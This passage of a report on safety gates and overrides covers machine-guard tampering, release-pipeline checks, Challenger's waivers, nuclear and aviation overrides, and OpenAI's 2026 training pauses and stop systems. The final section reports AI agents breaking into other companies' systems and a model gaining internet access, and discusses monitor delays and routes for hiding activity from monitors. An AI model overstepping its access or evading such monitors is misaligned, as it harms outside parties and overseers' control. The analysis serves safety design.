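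Half of the respondents could recall a disabled guard that a superior had known about. In companies where managers tolerated disabling guards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% in other companies, and 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by a disabled guard, compared with 18%. Some of this difference may be due to company size, because small companies tolerated the practice more and had more disabled guards.

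The total harm is uncertain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the survey, puts it at about 10,000 injuries a year. That figure probably comes from an expert estimate in DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) that disabled guards cause more than a quarter of accidents on machines. Apfeld and colleagues had found that official accident statistics did not record tampering.

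Even so, the estimates are large enough to affect design. A block that people disable 10% of the time falls just short of SIL 1, however reliable its hardware is. In the earlier cost example with the most serious harm, that rate also makes an escalated override better than a hard block. A designer who expects a hard block to be as unpopular as an awkward machine guard should first fix what would make it unpopular, or else choose a weaker check.

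### Removing the reason to disable a block

In *Machine safety* (KANBrief, 2012), Ralf Apfeld argues that manufacturers should first design the machine so that people have as little reason as possible to disable its guards. They should then make the guards harder to disable, and finally have the controls detect a disabled guard. If the first step fails, he argues, anything added later can only be corrective.

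*Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024), the international standard on interlocks for machine guards, follows the same order. Its clause "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" begins with the design of the system and a method for assessing it, and only then covers additional measures against defeat. An annex covers people's motives. Under the standard, a disabled interlock is partly the designer's fault, because a designer can foresee that people will disable a guard that obstructs them.

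A designer lists every task that people do on the machine, including clearing jams and setting up, and checks whether each can be done reasonably quickly with the guard working. Suppose a machinist has to watch a tool cut while adjusting it, but the guard hides the tool. A larger window may be enough. If not, the machine can have a setting-up mode that allows movement with the guard open, but only slowly and only while the machinist holds down a button. The block then stays in place during that task but checks a different condition. In the 2006 study, about 11% of operators wanted a better view of the work, and more than 8% wanted an additional operating mode.

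Under German safety guidance, a machine that gives people a strong incentive to tamper with it counts as unsafe, and companies must not operate it, according to Mining Report's *Playing Dangerously with Fire*. By the same rule, a launch check that staff constantly want to avoid would be a defect in the gate, even if nobody has avoided it yet.

Designers can't always remove the incentive. A machinist who wants to work faster than any safe speed will always have a reason to disable the guard, and so will a company that wants to release a product before its tests are finished. In those cases the designer has to rely on obstruction and detection. The evidence for removing the incentive is also indirect. It consists mostly of people's stated reasons, and neither survey compared machines before and after such a change.

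### Required checks in a release pipeline

Software companies usually release new versions through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that build the program, test it and send it to users. An administrator can make one of the tests a required check, so that the pipeline stops unless the test passes. Whether this is a hard interlock depends on who has permission to change the test or the pipeline.

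The check covers every launch only if the pipeline is the only way to reach users. If engineers can also install a version by hand on the company's servers, they can bypass the check, so the servers should accept only versions that carry proof of having passed. To stay independent, the check should run under an account that the release team doesn't control and use results that the team can't edit. For the check to fail closed, the pipeline has to treat a missing, skipped or unfinished test as a failure. Some platforms count a skipped test as a pass, a flaw comparable to the loose lever at Buncefield. When a launch is blocked, the message should give the test's name, the result and the limit, and show whether the test itself crashed.

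Someone can test the check by submitting a version that should fail and confirming that the pipeline stops it. If a hidden fault disables the check about once every two years, weekly tests leave it out of action about 0.5% of the time, and quarterly tests about 6%. But software faults mostly come from changes rather than wear, so the best times to test are after every change to the pipeline and before every important launch.

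Many pipelines also have an administrator's exemption, which lets certain accounts continue past a failed required check. If the head of the release team has such an account, the check is only an overridable warning for the person with the most to gain from the launch. If only people outside the team can use the exemption, it is an escalated override. A small company's only administrators may be its one or two most senior engineers, so the check can easily end up as an overridable warning without anyone having decided that it should be.

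An emergency path is a faster route for urgent releases, such as when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Without one, people will make their own, probably by borrowing an administrator's account. The path should skip the slow checks and keep the quick ones, as the army's generators keep their overspeed protection when their other protections are off. It should also close automatically after the release, because people so often disabled machine guards for one task and then left them off. Returning to a version that has already passed the gate is usually the safest emergency release, so a rollback should need the fewest checks.

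The least visible weakness is that the team may be able to edit the check itself. Suppose a model update can go out only if it gives fewer than 20 dangerous answers on a test of 1,000 questions, and the team stores that limit in a file with the rest of its code. The update gives 23. An engineer changes the limit to 25, a colleague on the same team approves the change, and the update passes when the pipeline runs again. Nobody has used an exemption, so the log contains no override.

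Because the team could lift that check, it was always an overridable warning rather than a hard interlock. In one respect it was worse than an ordinary warning, which at least records that someone dismissed it. The change may have been reasonable, since the four questions that pushed the total over the limit may have been badly written, but the people who decided that were the ones who wanted to launch.

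Teams can weaken a check in other ways without meaning to cheat, such as deleting a question that seems unfair or rerunning the test because its results vary. If an unsafe update has a 30% chance of passing each attempt by luck, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The rule should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

Citigroup's software had a similar weakness. It let traders change a maximum trade size without the required approval.

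The release team should be able to read, but not change, the limit, the test questions, the list of required checks and the list of administrators. Any edit should require another group's approval, and the pipeline should record which version of the check each release passed. The restriction must also cover coding agents (AI systems that write and submit code), because an agent working under the team's account can edit whatever the team can. Someone must still be able to change the check, so the restriction can't rule out a bad edit, but it can ensure that nobody who wants a particular launch can make one alone.

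The group that owns the check has to respond quickly. If correcting a faulty question takes two weeks, the release team will have a good reason to look for another way to launch.

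## Who may override a block, and on what conditions

Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost on 28 January 1986, the manager responsible for getting the boosters ready decided himself, flight after flight, whether a launch was allowed to go ahead despite a failed check.

### Challenger's launch constraint

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Hot gas leaking through one joint destroyed Challenger 73 seconds after launch and killed its crew of seven. NASA had rated the O-rings "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the vehicle.

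At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, a launch constraint stood until someone had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed one after engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an earlier flight in June 1985 and found that its main O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded that O-ring by 0.171 inches, although the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches, and had begun to erode the second O-ring.

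Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight that followed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight, and Mulloy testified that the constraint was still in effect, and waived, for that flight too. Because he could lift the constraint alone, it was only an overridable warning for him, though it sounded like a hard interlock. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management, but managers at that level and the one above knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The paperwork certifying the shuttle as ready was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

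The constraint could also have disappeared without a waiver. In December 1985 Thiokol suggested closing the O-ring problems in NASA's records, although its engineers were still working on a fix. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the suggestion, but two entries in the tracking report wrongly showed the problem as resolved.

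Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who examined three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three had complied with NASA's rules. Waiving a requirement was a formal procedure. Her finding is hard to reconcile with Marshall's failure to report the constraint upwards, but she may well be right about the waivers. That would be worse for a designer, because staff could follow a waiver procedure every time and still get a dangerous result.

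The constraint arose from a problem with a nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, which crews assembled at the launch site. Marshall's documents are inconsistent about whether the constraint covered both. Enforcing it would have grounded the shuttle either way, since every booster had both kinds of joint.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). Cold rubber springs back slowly. In a 1985 bench test that imitated the opening of a joint, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, and one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. One at 50°F had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest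 temperature on any earlier flight.

At that point Thiokol had something close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by its recommendation not to launch, but said he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. The company held this power, rather than its engineers. Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour, and two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until it was clear that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol recommended launching.

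The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Two of the managers remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Lund, however, testified that contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove it would fail, and he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that, because five of the seals held.

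When Thiokol rejoined the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly later said no one had polled him. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. He had no part in the company's decision, and the managers with him said they would pass on his concerns "in advisory capacity". The Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

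A rule about overrides is of little use for a hazard that has no written check. Late that night, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager one level up, and told him that rough seas were keeping ships from recovering the boosters and that NASA might lose the parachutes. The launch criteria treated weather in the recovery area only as an advisory, but they required managers to discuss it. They set no limit on joint temperature, so Mulloy thought there was nothing to waive and did not tell Aldrich about the O-rings.

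### NASA's technical authority and formal dissent

After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA gave formal power over technical and safety requirements to people outside its programmes, whom it calls technical authorities. NASA's training slides *Technical Authority* (2007) describe them as a means of independent oversight. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) lists three kinds, covering engineering, safety and health.

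NASA's (2024) rules for space flight programmes, in force until December 2025, require technical authorities to have funding independent of the programme. Managers at their own centre sign their performance appraisals. Nobody may accept a remaining safety risk without the technical authorities' formal agreement. If the risk is to people, those people or their spokesperson must also consent. Hardly anyone outside the booster project understood the danger of Challenger's O-ring, which John Young, who headed the Astronaut Office, called "the secret seal", so the crew had no chance to consent or refuse.

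A waiver request must give the reasons for it and evaluate the risk. The level of the organisation that set the requirement decides whether to grant the waiver, and the next level of management above the applicant is notified. These rules alone would not have been enough in 1985, because Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself, so he was the obvious person to lift it. Requiring a technical authority to agree would probably have prevented him from lifting it alone.

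At NASA, someone who disagrees with a decision can either support it or raise a formal dissent. If there is time, the two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on and the reasons for their different positions. In an emergency, they can present it orally and write it down later. The statement goes to managers at least two levels above the original decision, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator.

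A dissent does not stop work by itself. If a technical authority and a programme manager disagree, the manager may "proceed at risk" during the appeal, provided that the next level of management knows. This makes sense for a design choice that engineers can reverse, but a launch would make the appeal pointless. A launch gate should therefore treat an unresolved safety dissent as a stop.

The authorities aren't fully independent. A programme manager must agree to the appointment of the programme's own engineering authority, and appeals end with the agency's Administrator, even when the complaint is about the agency itself. In Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, NASA employees invoked the dissent process against agency-wide measures and addressed their dissent to the Interim Administrator.

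It is hard to tell how much the system has improved safety. The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 flights without a loss. NASA's safety panel still stresses the need for strong and independent technical authority as NASA relies more on commercial companies, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

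### Nuclear emergencies, broken aircraft parts and bypass permits

An American nuclear plant must comply with its licence and its technical specifications, which set limits on how it operates. Read literally, these requirements could oblige operators to obey a limit even when doing so would make an accident worse. In July 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 5–0 to publish a proposed remedy (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*). The resulting rule is 10 CFR 50.54(x) in the US Code of Federal Regulations.

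The rule lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious alternative within the licence that would protect people adequately. Paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that this is the lowest-ranking person who may approve it. The newer Part 53 of the regulations, in the eCFR, has almost the same rule but also accepts approval by a "generally licensed reactor operator". Other NRC rules require the plant to report the departure within an hour.

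A plant's staff can depart from the licence on their own authority to protect the public, but not merely to keep the plant running. They need no permission from the regulator in an emergency because there may be no time to ask, but they do need it when there is time. Sometimes a minor breach of a technical specification would force a plant to shut down without any benefit to safety. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that the emergency rule may not cover such cases, and that the NRC can then choose not to enforce the requirement for a while.

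An airliner has so many parts that something is often broken, and a fault as minor as a failed reading light doesn't justify grounding it. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. The airline writes the list and the regulator approves it. The list must be at least as strict as a master list for that type of aircraft.

Each entry gives the number of units that must still work, a deadline for the repair, and any conditions, such as a lower maximum altitude or an extra check by a mechanic. In the US the deadline is usually three, ten or 120 days, depending on the item, though some entries set their own limit. Mechanics label the broken item so that the crew know about it. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. The captain can refuse an aircraft even if the list allows the flight.

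The airline and the regulator make the difficult part of the decision long before the flight, without the pressure of passengers waiting at the gate. The mechanic and the captain then decide whether an entry on the list applies. Because a list cannot cover every combination of faults, the crew must also judge whether two permitted faults are dangerous together.

Chemical plants and refineries often have to switch off a protective device to repair or test it while the plant runs. A bypass permit records which device is off, why, who approved the bypass, when the device must be back on, and what will substitute for it until then. For example, while technicians repair a tank's overfill switch, an operator might watch a separate gauge, ready to close the valve. The standard IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that the substitute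 reduces the risk enough.

The time limit on a bypass can determine whether the system keeps its SIL rating. In the earlier testing example, hidden faults disabled the protective system for about 61 hours a year. An eight-hour bypass raises this to 69 hours. If someone forgets to end the bypass and it lasts a week, the total is 229 hours, or 2.6% of the year, and the system falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1. If an operator stands in for the device during that week and would catch nine hazards in ten, the bypass adds the equivalent of only 17 hours, and the system stays just within SIL 2.

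### Six conditions for an override

These arrangements differ in many ways, but they have enough in common to suggest what a sound override needs.

| Condition | Nuclear emergency | Minimum equipment list | Bypass permit | Challenger's constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different person decides | A senior operator, who may be running the shift | The airline and regulator, in advance | Someone other than the technician | No, Mulloy decided |
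| The reason is on paper first | No, approval comes first and the report later | Yes, in the list | Yes, on the permit | Not in the papers for the last flight |
| It covers one case | One emergency | One fault on one aircraft | One device | One flight at a time, but repeatedly |
| It expires | When the emergency ends | On the repair deadline | At a stated time | After each flight, then renewed |
| Something else protects meanwhile | The action is itself the protection | Limits, procedures or spare units | A named substitute | A second O-ring, already damaged once |
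| Someone reviews it afterwards | The NRC | The airline's maintenance staff | The plant, from its log | Nobody above Marshall |

The person running the operation should not be the one who decides whether to override a block, because they have the most to gain from going ahead. The nuclear rule separates these roles least, since the senior operator who approves the override may already be in charge of the plant. This is probably acceptable because the rule covers only actions that protect the public, so the operator has little reason to misuse it.

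Writing down the reason before overriding a block lets reviewers check later whether it was sound, and shows the approver what the decision depends on. A waiver for Challenger's O-rings might have had to state that the second seal would hold at the forecast temperature, and anyone with the bench results could have challenged that claim.

Limiting each override to one case is not enough if people can renew it indefinitely. Before the Challenger accident, every shuttle flight that returned safely made the next waiver for the booster joint look more reasonable, although the joint had not improved. One remedy is to send a second waiver of the same requirement to a higher level than the first, and to refuse a third until someone has fixed the problem or formally changed the requirement. NASA separates waivers from permanent changes, which need a request to the office responsible for the requirement.

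The block should return automatically when an override expires, because otherwise it may stay off, as many machine guards did. Whatever protection replaces the block in the meantime should not depend on anything that has already failed. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center relied partly on the second O-ring as a backup, but cold stiffens both rings, and hot gas had reached a second ring on an earlier flight.

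The later review should count overrides as well as examine each one. If approvers override a block in 95 of 100 cases, either its limit is wrong or they are approving requests without examining them. Either problem needs fixing. An exception clause in an AI company's policy can be checked against the same six conditions.

Nobody seems to have tested these conditions separately, so it is unclear which matter most. The case for them rests on accidents in which they were missing and on industries that have used them for decades. An override also has to be quick enough to use, since the block in the warfarin trial delayed treatment even though it had an override.

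### Why many people may stop a launch and few may permit one

Many people should be able to stop a launch, but only a few should be able to permit one, because permitting a launch by mistake can kill people, while a mistaken stop on the ground usually causes a delay.

Suppose ten people each have a 20% chance of noticing a hazard that the checks missed. The hazard gets through 80% of the time if only one of them can stop the launch, but only 11% of the time if any of them can and they notice things independently. Letting any one of several people approve an override increases the risk instead. If ten managers each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous requests, again independently, a team that asks them in turn until one says yes will get its approval 65% of the time.

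The drawback is more false stops. If each of the ten people wrongly stops 2% of safe launches, together they stop 18%. A stop by one person should therefore hold only until a named reviewer, who doesn't answer to the launch team, has reviewed it. If the review takes an hour, D in the cost rule stays small and people can reasonably speak up on weak evidence.

A stop also needs fixed wording. There was ice all over the pad on the morning of Challenger's launch, though it did not cause the accident. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had never seen a launch in such conditions. The head of its shuttle division told his managers to make sure NASA knew Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them told the meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly, and NASA's managers did not take this as a "no-go". The Commission also found Rockwell's position ambiguous, though it criticised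 NASA for appearing to demand proof of danger.

If each participant had been required to answer "go" or "no-go", with anything else counting as "no-go", Rockwell's statement would have stopped the countdown. The same rule would have helped the night before, when a manager asked whether anyone disagreed and treated silence as agreement, because Boisjoly and McDonald would each have had to say "go" or stop the launch.

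The right to stop a launch does little good if using it can end a career or requires persuading an angry customer first. The same is true of an engineer's veto over an AI training run. It also matters who can withdraw a veto. Thiokol's engineers lost theirs in half an hour because their managers could speak for them.

### What a second approver adds

Many organisations require two people to approve an override. If each person wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1).

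Approvers often make the same mistake for the same reason, such as having read the same misleading report or working for the same impatient boss. The beta-factor model from reliability engineering is a simple way to account for this. Engineers developed it for duplicate parts that can fail from a common cause, such as a flood that disables two pumps. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures affects both parts at once and that the rest are independent.

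If p is the chance that one approver is wrong, the chance that both are wrong is about

βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p at 10% and β at 30%, shared mistakes contribute 3% and independent ones contribute 0.07², or 0.49%, for a total of about 3.5%. Adding a second approver therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about three, rather than the ten it would if all mistakes were independent.

| Share of mistakes in common (β) | Two approvers both wrong | Three approvers all wrong |
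|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

When β is 30%, a third approver hardly helps, because no number of approvers can bring the total below 3%. Keeping two approvers and reducing β to 10% helps much more. To reduce β, the two can work for different managers, read the original data instead of a shared summary, and write down their decisions before they talk to each other. Challenger's launch passed several levels of review, but the upper levels' paperwork left out the O-ring problem, so their approval added almost no protection against it.

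These figures also assume that adding a second approver doesn't make either one less careful. Each may relax because someone else is checking. If that raises p from 10% to 24%, with β still at 30%, the pair wrongly approve about as often as one careful person working alone, or 10% of the time.

Two people may sign off on an override without both checking the same risk. Under a rule that FindLaw reproduces, a US nuclear plant may waive its limits on an employee's working hours. A manager has to find that the waiver is needed for safety or security, and a supervisor has to meet the employee face to face and judge whether they can work safely. This is a sensible division of labour, but only the supervisor judges fatigue, so if the supervisor misses it 10% of the time, the manager's signature doesn't reduce that rate.

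Requiring a second approver also blocks more safe launches. In the earlier example, a single approver wrongly refused to override 30% of false alarms. If two must agree, and 30% of their mistaken refusals are shared, that figure rises to about 47%. Counting the extra review time, two approvers are the best design only when an unsafe launch is roughly 13 to 20 times as bad as a false block. One approver is better below that range, and a hard block with no override is better above it. The range is only a rough guide because nobody has measured β for managers who approve launches, but it suggests that an organisation that keeps wanting to add approvers should consider removing the override.

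### Checks that should have no override

A check should have no override when waiting is safe, the harm is severe and irreversible, the check measures the hazard directly, and no plausible emergency would make it better to go ahead.

Several checks in earlier sections meet this standard. Nobody needs to run a microwave oven with its door open, or to fire the Therac-25's full-strength beam at a patient without the target in place. A launch gate should also block a rocket's engines from starting while workers are on the pad. For any kind of launch, nobody should be able to override the gate's record of who approved what, because someone who can switch off the log can hide every other override.

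A temperature limit for the O-rings is a less obvious case. Challenger could have waited for a warmer day, and the harm was about as severe as possible. But engineers could not say exactly at what temperature the danger began, and a flight at 75°F had also had some leakage. Mulloy's worry that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April was not absurd. An escalated override decided by someone outside Marshall would probably have been reasonable until the engineers had better data.

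The main argument against any absolute block is that no designer can foresee every situation, as Rogers, the airline captain, argued about aircraft. The nuclear rule gives this argument considerable support, because few industries are regulated more strictly, yet the NRC lets a plant depart from any licence condition or technical specification if public safety immediately requires it. An absolute block may also lead people to disable the equipment, with no approver, no time limit and often no record.

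An override exposes whoever can grant it to pressure. The pressure on Lund worked because his change of mind could release the launch. If nobody at Thiokol or Marshall could have lifted the limit that night, there would have been no reason to press him. Unforeseen situations are also a much weaker reason to allow overrides for a launch than for a flight or a running reactor, because a launch can usually wait.

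As with a release pipeline, somebody must be able to change an absolute block, but not for the launch they are deciding on. If changing the limit requires new evidence, approval from outside the project and a wait of, say, two weeks, a mistaken block can still be corrected, but not during a half-hour break from a conference call.

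## Gates before and during a large training run

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models twice between July and October 2026. Its announcements about those pauses, together with the rules it published afterwards, give the most detailed public account of how an AI company decides whether a large training run may start, continue or restart.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the July incident, in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed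 the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. In early August, it found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have what it calls critical cybersecurity capabilities. It then paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. The company told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its announcement *Path to Astra*.

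Before ending the hold, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. It did not publish how much evidence would be enough, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had met this condition. Without a threshold set in advance, people who want to start a run can always argue that they already have enough evidence.

The second pause began in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

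### Permission to start a run

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company's *Safety Systems* page describes as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The details below come from press accounts. The fullest is Bu's (卜) *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from a Chinese financial news site.

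Under the guidelines, a research team may not start or continue a large RL run without a written safety case. The case has to cover how the team will train the model to behave as intended, contain it, and monitor what it does. Someone else then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and separately estimating the risk. The team has to answer the dissent.

The case next goes to several senior leaders, such as the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run alone. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the guidelines make this part of their performance reviews.

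In this report's terms, the dissent is an overridable warning, because the team can answer it and carry on. It probably helps the reviewers most, since they are likely to make the same mistakes if they read only the team's own document. In the earlier figures for approvers, a third reviewer who shares many of the others' mistakes adds little. Giving the reviewers a document that the team didn't write may therefore help more than adding the third veto. Bu doesn't make clear whether the dissenter has to come from outside the team, which would matter considerably.

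The vetoes are stronger than the power that OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* gives its internal Safety Advisory Group. That group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, so its advice is a block with an escalated override. Under the September guidelines, the leaders would need the head of safety's agreement. Whether the chief executive can overrule a veto is not public.

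One of the reviewers may lead research and so have a stake in the run. This does little harm, since that person can refuse a run but can't approve one alone. A bigger worry is that all the reviewers named in press accounts are senior managers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi proposes also giving vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level.

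An earlier blog post, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, proposed requiring sign-off from each of four groups before a run continued past a checkpoint, and claimed that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch. That is doubtful, because NASA's contractor had something close to a veto and gave it up. A veto may also affect who is appointed to hold it, since a company in a hurry has a reason to choose someone who rarely says no.

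OpenAI had begun to put the guidelines' recommendations into practice, but it still called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Six weeks later, the company announced that research jobs in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

### Alerts and stops during the run

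A run that was safe to start can become unsafe, so the gate has to keep operating while the model trains. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected worrying activity. If the activity has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

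The teams have to prove that the alarm is wrong, whereas Challenger's engineers felt, on the night before the launch, that they had to prove the danger. But the activity continues while the teams investigate, so the alert is only advisory for the first half-hour. After that, the rule takes effect only if someone carries it out.

The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Like the warning horn in British train cabs, this protects against someone who is asleep but not against someone who presses the button and carries on. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it. A stronger rule would pause the run automatically until someone had cleared the alert.

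In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that decides whether its research jobs may go on using a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports three rules that matter for a launch gate:

- Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.
- A job gets no more output from the model within at most 35 seconds of an order to stop it.
- If Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output.

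The last rule makes the system fail-closed. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, published by The Insider, reports that it already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The article adds that the company constantly checks for models running outside the system. This check matters as much as the block, because a block has to cover every route a launch can take.

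According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, and the 35 seconds are counted from that order. If the targets from August still apply, worrying activity could continue for about an hour after monitoring detects it: 30 minutes before the alert, 30 more for the decision, and 35 seconds for the stop. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would shorten the hour by only about 1%, so faster decisions would help far more.

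Some stops have to cover more than one run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the guidelines require the company to start a plan for pausing every affected run. Suppose ten runs rely on the same protected environment. A flaw in it endangers all ten, so all ten should stop. But stopping them costs ten times as much as stopping one, which gives anyone in charge of a run more reason to play down the flaw. The person who judges how serious it is should therefore not be in charge of any of the ten.

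### Restarting a run

Before the restart on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences. The company repaired the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and its means of stopping jobs. It then resumed training with the models cut off from the internet. The company concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take more effort. The result also depends on how capable the testers were, so a restart that was reasonable for one model may not be for the next.

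OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had reported vulnerabilities they found in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). As far as the public record shows, OpenAI based the restart on its own tests and its own judgement of the results.

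The table classifies the main requirements by who can get past them.

| Requirement | Effect | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Approved safety case | Without one, a frontier RL run should not start or continue | Hard block for the team; Control Room now applies this rule to jobs with agents |
| Written dissent | The team has to answer it | Overridable warning |
| Senior reviewers' vetoes | One refusal stops the run | Hard block for the team, with no published override |
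| Alert not cleared in 30 minutes | OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity | Advisory at first, then a rule that people have to carry out |
| Priority alert not acknowledged | The run pauses automatically | Overridable warning, since acknowledging the alert prevents the pause |
| Order to stop a job | The model's output ends within 35 seconds | Hard block, though who can lift it is not public |
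| Failure of Control Room | All output ends | Hard block, fail-closed |

OpenAI has not published who may restart a job that Control Room has stopped, so that entry in the stop order's row is unknown. The answer could change the order's classification. When OpenAI tested a long-running model internally before July, a monitor could pause a session, and the user could examine it and continue if the alarm was false, as OpenAI explained at the time. That pause was an overridable warning, and a Control Room stop is one too if a researcher can lift it in the same way, however quickly the stop takes effect.

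OpenAI has not published how often the reviewers have refused a run. CIOL notes that the company also hasn't said how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell a careful gate from one that approves everything. The two pauses don't show how strict the reviewers are, because both followed incidents rather than refusals, and OpenAI introduced most of these rules after the first pause. The company did withhold a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but that was a decision about its release.

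### What a pause costs, and who pays

The cost rule can be applied to a single alert. If q is the chance that the alert is true, H the harm from carrying on, and D the cost of an unnecessary pause, then pausing is better when

q·H > (1−q)·D

If staff pause a job unless they are at least 99% sure the alert is false, they are treating the harm from ignoring a real alert as at least 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. That seems reasonable when a pause loses an hour of computing and the harm might be an attack on another company.

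It may be better to pause the run first and investigate afterwards. If one in 50 alerts is true and each investigation takes half an hour, pausing first wastes about 24.5 hours of computing for every true alert. This is worthwhile if the damage the model could do by running for another half-hour would outweigh the lost computing time.

Stopping a company's largest run is a much harder decision. OpenAI says that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused, it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable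 standards. A common standard would lower D in the rule, because a company that paused would lose less ground to its rivals.

D also includes some harm to safety, because safety research needs computing too, and a pause can delay work that would make the next run safer. This is presumably why OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment jobs when it moved paused work into its more secure environment.

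Monitoring uses computing power even when it doesn't stop a run. OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20% of the computing used for the inference it monitors (inference means using a model to produce output). In a 100-day RL run that spends half its computing on inference, monitoring would use as much computing as about ten days of the run. That is close to the length of the September pause, but a pause also loses time against competitors, which adding computers can't recover.

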